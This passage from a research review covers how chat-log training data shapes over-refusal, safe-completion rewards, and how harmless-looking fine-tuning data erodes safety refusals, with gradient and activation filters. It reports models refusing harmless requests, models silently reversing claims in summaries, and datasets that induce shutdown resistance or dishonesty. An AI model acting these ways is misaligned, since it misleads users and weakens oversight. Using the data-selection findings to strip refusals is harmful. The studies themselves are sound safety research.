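The second row is the most surprising result, because thanking someone for a question doesn't express reluctance, yet it caused nearly as much over-refusal as an apology. A fixed opening on every safety example probably gives the model a shortcut. It can produce the opening whenever a prompt resembles those examples, and the rest of the answer follows from there. Without a fixed opening, the model has to begin with something specific to the request.

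The shortcut seems to rely on individual words. In another experiment, the researchers added refusal openings only to the roughly 51 examples that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless questions about shooting, such as those about photography, fell from 88% to 72%. Adding the openings to examples with other words left it at 88% or 90%. In the same test with "kill", compliance fell by only three questions out of 50, which could be chance.

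Specific explanations also work better than vague ones. When the explanations named the act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal"), Llama refused 20% of the safe prompts, compared with 34% when the explanations referred only to "this kind of behavior". Their length mattered little, since cutting each explanation to its first sentence left over-refusal at 26%.

Applying this rewriting method to a chat log would take some care, because every safety prompt in these experiments was meant to be harmful. If a chatbot wrongly refused the question about cleaning products, removing its apology would leave a lecture on poisonous gas, and the model would learn to lecture. The method suits correct refusals, but a wrongly refused prompt needs a new, helpful answer.

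Training a model on reasons alone also makes its refusals harder to count. A keyword search would find almost none in its answers, even when the model had given no help.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Rewriting a refusal still leaves the model with only two options, to help or to decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from that choice when training GPT-5. The earlier approach taught models to infer the user's intent from the prompt and then comply or refuse. This works when someone announces a plan to hurt people, but many requests could come from either a professional or a criminal.

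Their example is a technical question about the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3, trained with the earlier approach, answered in full. When the researchers asked for the same information in a prompt that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", o3 refused flatly.

Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores how well an answer complies with the safety policy, s, and another scores how helpful it is, h. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is their product:

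reward = h × s

Helpfulness includes doing what the user asked, offering a safe alternative, and explaining a refusal well. Some invented scores for the ignition question show how the product works.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation with some risky detail | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| No specifications, but advice on safety standards and where professionals find the data | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
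| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A reward for correct refusals alone would give the last two answers the same score. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores trains the model to give the most useful answer that stays within the policy. An answer that scores zero for safety earns no reward, however helpful it is.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity so that the test is whether the answer would make wrongdoing materially easier, rather than whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves operate with a broad overview of well-known methods, but not a working procedure. Intent still matters, because the model should decline if the user says they want to blow up a building, even when the information would otherwise be acceptable.

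Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and kept everything else the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides their safety training. They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of which concerned illegal activity. A language model labelled each prompt's intent and graded the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4.

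| Intent | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness | o3 to GPT-5: safety | o3 to GPT-5: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | Up 9 points | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Up more than 1 grade | Up 10 points | Higher |

"Dual-use" here means that the prompt seems legitimate but the answer could help someone cause harm. This category overlaps heavily with what the rest of the field calls "borderline".

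External reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. Three to five of them compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time; the rest were ties. They also rated 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's as safe, and found GPT-5's answer more helpful 56% of the time and o3's 32% of the time.

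The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, safe completion was as safe as refusal training on these prompts and about half a grade more helpful. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity in the main test, though Yuan and colleagues think those extra failures were probably minor.

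A model can gain one or two helpfulness grades on a malicious prompt while still declining it, because the grading scale gives a flat refusal 1, safety education 2 and a useful alternative 3. These better refusals are worth having if the user turns out to be innocent, but the large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts isn't evidence that the model has stopped refusing harmless requests. The small gains on benign and dual-use prompts are more relevant to over-refusal.

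Safe completion can even increase refusals if partial refusals are counted. On the ignition question, GPT-5 declined to give the specifications that o3 had supplied and instead offered a checklist for talking to manufacturers. OR-Bench's classification prompt would count that as an indirect refusal. Yuan and colleagues don't report results on XSTest or OR-Bench, so their study doesn't show how much safe completion reduces over-refusal on the usual benchmarks.

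The supervised stage of the method may be the easiest part to reuse on a chat log. OpenAI gave a reasoning model each prompt and the written safety policy, and asked it to answer directly, give a limited safe answer, or refuse and offer alternatives. A judge model discarded unsafe answers. OpenAI then trained on the original prompt and the new answer, without the policy, so that the model had to learn to apply it unaided. The same steps would work on prompts from WildChat, with the developer's own policy in place of OpenAI's. They have not been tested as a way to reduce over-refusal in a small open model, and Yuan and colleagues suspect that stronger models learn the method better.

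### When a softer answer hides what it changed

Users can tell from a refusal that the model hasn't done what they asked, but they may not be able to tell from a softened answer. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking models to summarize documents. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except that one made a claim the model would accept and the other made the opposite claim. A model can summarize a claim without endorsing it, so it should report either one faithfully. The researchers accepted summaries with a clearly separate disclaimer, but not summaries that weakened or reversed the claim.

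All 22 models tested were less faithful to a document when they disagreed with it. The intermediate versions of Tülu 3 are the most useful for studying training data, because they show the effect of each stage. The 8B model's drop in faithfulness on documents it disagreed with was 3.8 percentage points after SFT without safety data, 6.3 points after SFT with it, and 26.1 points after DPO. Safety examples may therefore make a model slightly more inclined to alter what it reads, but most of the increase came after DPO.

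The type of failure also changed. On documents with false health claims, prejudice or similar content, the 70B model silently reversed the claim in 6.2% of summaries after SFT and in 46.9% after DPO. Hedging, which a reader might notice, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. On such documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3% of summaries. The refusals are over-cautious, since summarizing a bad argument is harmless in most settings, but they don't mislead readers about what the document said.

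Zahraei and colleagues suspect that DPO has this effect because its preference pairs mark faithful summaries of objectionable text as rejected. That is plausible, but safety data can't be the whole explanation, because in their own training without it, SFT still produced a gap of 8.7 points and DPO added another 11.5. A preference for true statements, which is desirable almost everywhere else, could produce the same result.

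Their study didn't include GPT-5 or test safe completion. OpenAI's example answers disclose what they leave out, so the method doesn't have to lead to silent changes. But an outside developer who rewrites the answers in a chat log could easily introduce them. Users often paste in text and ask for a summary, translation or edit. If a rewriting model tones down a hostile letter while translating it, a safety classifier will pass the result, and a reward model that favors polite prose will score it highly. To catch this, the developer has to compare the answer with the text the user supplied.

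### Answering unclear prompts with a question

Unclear prompts can also be either deleted or given better answers. For a request such as "alignment in excel vb.net", one of the fragments that RIP filtered out, the model could guess what the user means, ask for clarification, or give the most likely answer while stating its assumption and inviting a correction.

Filters for refusals may remove the clarifying questions already in a log. The taxonomy of von Recum and colleagues counts the reply "I need your location to find the nearest restaurant" as a refusal. The reply tells the user what to send next, but it doesn't fulfil the request, so it falls under missing context. The judge in *Refuse without Refusal* instead counts a clarification of an ambiguous request as compliance, as long as the reply contains no disclaimer. A developer who deletes everything the taxonomy counts as a refusal would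 delete most of the examples that teach a model to ask clarifying questions.

Asking makes sense when a guess is likely to be wrong and a question costs the user little. Let p be the chance that the model guesses the meaning correctly, and c the cost of an extra message as a fraction of the value of a good answer. If the user replies and the model then answers well, asking is worth 1 − c and guessing is worth p, so the model should ask when

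1 − c > p

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and that asking a clarifying question first ensures a correct answer but reduces its value by 10%. Asking is then worth 0.9. If the model has a 60% chance of guessing the user's meaning correctly, guessing is worth only 0.6, so it should ask. For a clearer request, where the chance is 95%, guessing is worth 0.95, so the model should just answer.

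A test that grades only the next reply doesn't measure the benefit of asking a clarifying question. It might give the guess an average score of 0.6 and the question a score close to zero, because the question contains no answer. Preference training has the same bias if the reward model scores each reply alone. The confident guess becomes the chosen answer, and the question becomes the rejected one. RIP's rule on the length of the rejected answer would then remove the prompt, since a clarifying question is rarely 300 words long.

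Common benchmarks give developers a misleading reason to delete unclear prompts. Training on these prompts can teach a model to ask clarifying questions, but AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench all grade a single reply, and the last two leave out most vague requests. A model that learns to ask therefore gains little on these benchmarks, and it loses points if it starts to ask about requests that are already clear. Deleting the prompts removes that risk without lowering the model's scores. A fair comparison would include unclear prompts, simulate a user who answers the model's question, and grade the whole conversation.

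There is less evidence on training models for such requests than for refusals. In earlier work reviewed by von Recum and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues found that language models did worse than people on incomplete, ambiguous and otherwise unanswerable questions. Deng and colleagues had promising results from training models on synthetic examples that explain why a question has no known answer. Explaining a problem is a step towards asking about it, but if a user forgot to paste in their code, asking for the code helps them more than explaining the problem.

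Chat logs could supply better examples, because they often contain the missing information. If someone types "fix the error" and pastes in the code only after an unhelpful reply, the second message shows what the chatbot should have asked for. A developer could replace the unhelpful reply with a question that the user's next message answers. Retries with feedback are common in WildChat, so there should be many such examples, although many of those users were probably complaining about a bad answer to a clear request. The training data would also need clear requests with direct answers, or the model might learn to ask about everything, much as a model trained only on refusals learns to refuse everything.

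## Does removing unsafe-looking examples make a model safer?

Research since 2023 suggests that training examples with nothing harmful in them can do a lot to make a model help with harmful requests. Developers usually delete unsafe prompts from a chat log to prevent this, but they are assuming that the problem comes from the examples that look unsafe.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests and trained them on ordinary instruction data. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate each answer for harm from 1 to 5. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, the share of answers rated 5, the most harmful, rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training on the Dolly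 dataset had a slightly smaller effect on both models.

Training on openly harmful examples was far worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate reached 91.8% when the training data consisted only of 100 harmful requests with helpful answers. Adding 100 refusals of harmful requests to the same data held the rate to 23.0%. A developer therefore has good reason to remove harmful answers from a chat log but keep the correct refusals, which prompt filtering also deletes. These figures exaggerate the likely damage from a real log, where the harmful answers would be mixed with many thousands of ordinary ones.

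He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the harmless examples that most weaken a model's safety. They used keywords to remove malicious prompts and refusals from Alpaca, then chose sets of 100 from the remaining examples in different ways and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on each set. The table shows how many of 520 harmful requests each trained model answered in full.

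| Training data | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 13.0 |
| All of Alpaca | 34.6 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 65.8 |
| 100 Alpaca examples with gradients like those of harmful ones | 66.5 |
| 100 Alpaca examples that the model represents much like harmful ones | 71.0 |

Many of the selected examples were lists or maths problems. A toxicity filter would not remove an ordinary list, such as a list of dinner ideas. Lists seem to matter partly because of how the answers begin. When He and colleagues rewrote the answers in the random set as lists, the rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that such data teaches the model to open with something like "1." instead of "I'm sorry".

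These results come from old models and very small training sets, but the basic effect has reappeared in newer models. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that after training on harmless data, Llama 3 8B still represented harmful and harmless prompts differently but had become more likely to comply with both. If this is right, the same training should also reduce over-refusal, much as training on refusals alone increases it.

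The problem mainly affects developers who start from a finished chat model, because a base model that has never learned to refuse has little safety to lose.

### Finding examples by their effect on the model

If harmless-looking text can weaken refusals, a filter needs to judge training examples by something other than their wording. One option is to compare their gradients, which are lists of numbers, one per parameter, that give the direction in which each example pushes the model's parameters.

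Let g be the gradient for a training example, u the gradient for an unsafe answer, and η the size of the training step. After one small step on the training example,

fall in the loss on the unsafe answer ≈ η · (g · u)

The dot product g · u multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. In a model with two parameters, gradients of (2, 1) and (1, 3) would give 2 + 3 = 5. Training on the example would lower the loss, making the unsafe answer more likely, even if the example were a recipe. If the recipe's gradient were (2, −1) instead, the total would be 2 − 3 = −1, and the unsafe answer would become slightly less likely.

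In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (October 2026) used this idea to filter the whole Tulu 3 training mixture, about a tenth of which comes from WildChat. They compared the gradients of all 939,343 examples with those of 43,469 unsafe answers from a public safety dataset, grouping similar unsafe answers. They then removed the 20% of examples, about 188,000, whose gradients aligned most closely with those of the unsafe answers. They call the remaining data SafeTulu.

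Calculating and storing gradients for a large model would take too much time and space, so the gradients came from a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B. They cover only its last four blocks of layers and were compressed. The calculation took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

The first test of the method used models trained to write insecure code, which also begin giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In one such Mistral model, an insecure piece of code aligned with the harmful answers more closely than a secure one did 86.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In a similar Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%. In the original Mistral, before it was trained on insecure code, the figure was only 43.1%. This is a concern for anyone who wants to filter data before training, since the gradients didn't usefully identify the insecure code until the model had already been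 trained on it. The method could still work for more direct effects, which the SafeTulu experiment tested.

### Did SafeTulu make models safer?

Reddy and colleagues compared SafeTulu with the unfiltered data and with three other ways to remove 20% of it. The first removed examples at random. The second used Qwen 3 8B to score each prompt and answer together from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). The third used the gradient method of He and colleagues, which also takes into account how closely an example aligns with safe answers. They trained each model three times on each version of the data.

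The next table shows how often two automated attacks, labelled A and B, got the trained models to produce unsafe answers.

| Attack and model | Unfiltered (%) | Random removal (%) | Text judge (%) | Method of He and colleagues (%) | SafeTulu (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.67 | 52.00 | 47.33 | 46.33 | 37.00 |
| A, Llama 3.2 1B | 38.00 | 40.00 | 39.00 | 35.33 | 30.33 |
| A, Olmo 2 1B | 48.33 | 48.00 | 46.33 | 49.00 | 41.33 |
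| A, Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |
| B, Qwen 3 1.7B | 43.0 | 41.7 | 39.7 | 42.0 | 36.3 |
| B, Llama 3.2 1B | 42.7 | 43.3 | 41.7 | 43.3 | 39.7 |
| B, Olmo 2 1B | 47.0 | 46.0 | 45.7 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| B, Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7 | 43.7 | 43.3 | 41.3 | 37.7 |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate in every row, but the improvement was moderate. The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is relative, and corresponds to a drop of 10.67 percentage points for Qwen under attack A. Under attack B, the rates fell by 3.0 to 6.7 points, and about two in five attacks still worked. For the 8B model under attack A, SafeTulu's rate was only 1.7 points lower than the text judge's.

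These tests also measure resistance to deliberate attacks. They don't show how often the models would help someone who simply asked for something harmful.

### Was the text judge a fair comparison?

The text judge barely reduced attack success on the three smaller models, possibly because it ran out of unsafe examples long before it had removed 20% of the data. The table shows how much of some parts of Tulu 3 each method removed.

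| Part of Tulu 3 | Gradient filter removed (%) | Text judge removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 18.7 | 28.2 |
| WildJailbreak | 39.4 | 32.8 |
| WildGuard's training data | 41.0 | 44.3 |
| NuminaMath (maths) | 7.9 | 15.4 |
| GSM8K-style maths | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| CodeAlpaca (coding) | 17.3 | 15.5 |
| Scientific tasks | 21.3 | 15.7 |

Reddy and colleagues take the judge's nearly identical rates for maths as a sign that it responded only to surface content, but random tie-breaking is a simpler explanation. The filter selected at random among examples with the same score. If nearly all the maths, coding and science examples scored 0, and the filter had to remove some of them to reach 20%, it would have removed about the same share of each, as it did.

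If u is the share of Tulu 3 that scored above 0, and the filter removed all of that plus 15.5% of the rest, then

u + (1 − u) × 0.155 = 0.20

This gives u ≈ 5%. By this estimate, nearly three-quarters of the examples that the text judge supposedly removed for safety were picked at random from those it considered perfectly safe.

An experiment with Llama 3.2 1B fits this explanation. Reddy and colleagues varied the share of data they removed and measured the success of attack A.

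| Share removed | Text judge (%) | Gradient filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.00 | 38.00 |
| 5% | 36.33 | 35.00 |
| 10% | 35.00 | 33.67 |
| 20% | 39.00 | 30.33 |
| 40% | 43.00 | 39.00 |

When 5% or 10% of the data is removed, the two methods differ by 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. So a content filter that removes only a small share of the data may make a model slightly safer. The gradient filter's advantage appears at 20%, where it can still find harmful data and the text judge perhaps can't. Removing 40% undid the benefit with either method, and with the text judge the model ended up easier to attack than with no filter.

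### What happened to refusals and ability?

*Follow the Gradient* also comes closest of any known study to testing how safety filtering of WildChat affects over-refusal. It filtered a data mixture that includes WildChat, then measured refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts.

| Model | Unfiltered (%) | Random removal (%) | Text judge (%) | Method of He and colleagues (%) | SafeTulu (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
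| Qwen 3 1.7B | 65.3 | 69.7 | 69.2 | 63.6 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.9 | 61.6 | 70.0 | 55.7 | 67.1 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 49.5 | 47.7 | 57.3 | 47.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6 | 63.8 | 73.5 | 71.7 | 66.5 |

SafeTulu changed over-refusal by less than four points in either direction, so the models didn't become harder to attack just by refusing more.

The text judge's results are less encouraging. Three of the four models refused 8 to 10 percentage points more of the harmless prompts after filtering with the judge than after random removal, while Qwen's refusal rate was about the same. If most of what the judge removed was random, this comparison roughly isolates the effect of deleting the examples that looked unsafe. The higher refusal rates are what you would expect if the judge had deleted borderline prompts with helpful answers.

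The evidence is weak, though. Random removal lowered Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate by 9.3 points compared with no filter, for no obvious reason, so differences of this size may be noise. The judge also removed much of the two safety collections, WildJailbreak and the WildGuard training data, and either could have affected refusals more than WildChat did. Repeating the experiment on the WildChat examples alone would take fairly little compute at this scale.

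The models' other abilities changed little. Each cell in the next table gives the score with unfiltered data, then with SafeTulu.

| Test | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 19.8 → 22.4 | 15.3 → 15.8 | 14.4 → 13.6 | 29.3 → 31.6 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 37.2 → 46.1 | 43.8 → 43.4 | 38.0 → 38.0 | 66.9 → 66.1 |
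| GSM8K (school maths) | 52.6 → 58.1 | 33.4 → 32.6 | 35.2 → 36.7 | 68.5 → 67.5 |
| MATH 500 (harder maths) | 26.3 → 32.7 | 14.3 → 14.7 | 9.9 → 9.1 | 40.0 → 41.7 |
| MBPP (coding) | 37.8 → 40.2 | 24.9 → 25.6 | 12.7 → 12.7 | 55.3 → 55.2 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 24.1 → 27.1 | 19.3 → 19.8 | 22.6 → 23.0 | 45.1 → 45.9 |

Removing random examples raised Qwen's IFEval score to 45.2, almost as much as removing unsafe-looking ones did. Results varied widely across Qwen's three unfiltered training runs, so one probably went badly and lowered the unfiltered average.

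None of these tests measures open-ended conversation. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in chat logs, because removing WildChat from the Tülu 3 mixture lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score far more than any other score. SafeTulu keeps about four-fifths of its WildChat examples and may do fine on AlpacaEval 2, but we can't tell from these scores.

### What did the gradient filter remove?

The gradient filter removes different examples than a stricter toxicity filter would. It removed a slightly smaller share of WildChat than of Tulu 3 as a whole, and the WildChat examples it removed include the greeting "hi" with the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" Within WildChat, it removed English conversations at about 1.5 times the average rate. Reddy and colleagues suggest this may be because Tulu 3 is unusually clean, but the unsafe answers used for comparison are also in English, which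 could make other English text align with them more closely.

The filter also removed about 40% each of WildJailbreak and WildGuard's training data, although both contain many correct refusals. In one published pair of examples, it removed a one-line refusal and kept a longer one that suggested a legal way to spend time with dogs. This is only one pair, but it fits the earlier evidence that models learn less from stock refusals than from specific explanations.

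Elsewhere, the removed examples more often contained simple coding tasks, failed attempts to run code, and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues think short, direct tasks may reinforce a model's habit of complying immediately. They stress that these patterns are only correlations, and nobody has yet tested whether removing one of these types alone makes a model safer.

SafeTulu is therefore weak evidence for deleting unsafe-looking conversations from a chat log, because its gains came from a very different selection of data, most of which doesn't look unsafe.

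### Filters based on a model's internal activity

Zhang and colleagues measure an example's effect using the model's internal representations, or activations, instead of gradients. They average the activations for answers that comply with harmful requests, then subtract the average for refusals of the same requests. The result is a direction that represents compliance. An example gets a high score if its training answer lies further along this direction than the model's starting point.

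They took 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, removed the top-scoring 20%, and trained three chat models on the rest. The table shows how often five combinations of model and data led to unsafe answers on a test of direct harmful requests.

| Model and training data | Before training (%) | After unfiltered training (%) | After filtered training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.75 | 23.75 | 14.25 |
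| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.75 | 79.00 | 60.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.00 | 61.75 | 32.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.00 | 80.50 | 47.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.50 | 61.75 | 26.75 |

The table leaves out Qwen on Dolly because of a probable copying error in the published results. On three tests, Qwen's scores without filtering are identical to two decimal places to those of a different method on Llama 3.

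Filtering helped in all five cases, but every model was still less safe than before training. After filtered training on Dolly, Llama 3 answered nearly five times as many harmful requests as it had before. Removing the worst fifth of harmless data may not be enough to protect a chat model's existing refusals.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well Llama Guard 3, which reads the text, ranks examples by risk. Its ranking was useful on Alpaca. Llama 3 answered 43.75% of the harmful requests after training on the 1,000 examples that Llama Guard rated most likely to be unsafe, and 18.75% after training on the 1,000 it rated least likely, compared with 36.75% for random examples. On Dolly, the corresponding rates were 82.50%, 66.75% and 37.00%, so a developer who kept only the examples that Llama Guard rated safest would have ended up with a much less safe model than one who chose examples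 at random.

Training on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the lowest compliance scores reduced Llama 3's rate of unsafe answers to 1.50%, from 12.75% for the original model. The model may have become better at judging requests, or it may just refuse more often. The main results don't show which, because they count only unsafe answers.

*DataShield* (2026), a different method with the same name, combines signals from several safety-trained models and can also mask the risky part of an answer instead of deleting the whole example. The method reduced attack success while largely preserving usefulness. Masking is attractive for chat logs because it lets the developer keep the rest of a good reply when one paragraph is bad.

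Persona vectors apply the same idea to a model's character. As Lambert explains, a developer can start with a plain description of a trait. The method then averages the activations with the trait and those without it, separately, and takes the difference. To screen a chat log, a developer could measure how far each reply lies along the resulting direction. This might catch replies that flatter users or make things up, even when a toxicity filter would flag neither the prompt nor the reply, but it would only catch traits that somebody had thought to look for.

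*From Data to Behavior* (2026) also uses internal activity to predict unwanted behaviour before training, but it makes one prediction for a whole dataset. A developer could learn from it that a log is risky, but not which conversations to remove.

### Can anyone spot the problem by reading?

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a careful human reader improves on an automatic filter. They used datasets they had searched for, each containing about 150 prompts and answers that resembled ordinary training data but changed a model's behaviour in an unrelated way. For example, a model trained on one set of everyday questions apologised repeatedly when criticised.

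The search produced 6,575 such datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and giving instructions for self-harm. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read some of the datasets and predicted which behaviour each would cause. They were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets caused several of the eight behaviours and any of those counted as correct.

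GPT-5.6, a model from OpenAI, was right 86% of the time, which suggests AI could help with this kind of review. But when it missed the behaviour a dataset was designed to cause, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets also happened to cause. Counting only the intended behaviour, GPT-5.6 was right 57% of the time and the researchers were right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

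These datasets are synthetic and small, and Ye and colleagues found that some didn't produce the same effect when they repeated the training. We can't tell from the study how often similar problems arise in a real chat log, but they do occur outside the laboratory. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. After the model's release, the dataset turned out to have made it more dishonest. Developers therefore need to test the trained model for unwanted behaviour even if they have read every example.

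### Why pretraining results don't settle it

In pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of general text, developers often filter data to remove knowledge rather than to change what the model refuses. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained Anthropic models from scratch. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%, with no significant loss on other tests. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping some toxic text. They added posts from the web forum 4chan to the pretraining data of a 1-billion-parameter model. With 10% toxic data, the model's writing was at first more toxic than that of a model pretrained on clean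 data (49.50 versus 41.40 on a 100-point scale), but after DPO it was less toxic (27.45 versus 38.86). Li and colleagues think a model is easier to train away from toxicity when it has a clearer internal concept of it.

Neither result helps much in deciding whether to delete unsafe prompts from WildChat. Removing a few thousand chats about weapons won't erase what a model has already learned from the web, and a model can write less toxic text without getting better at deciding which requests to refuse. Later training can also override the effects of pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that post-training, the stage in which developers use chat logs, removed most of the effect that different pretraining data had on a model's personality traits.
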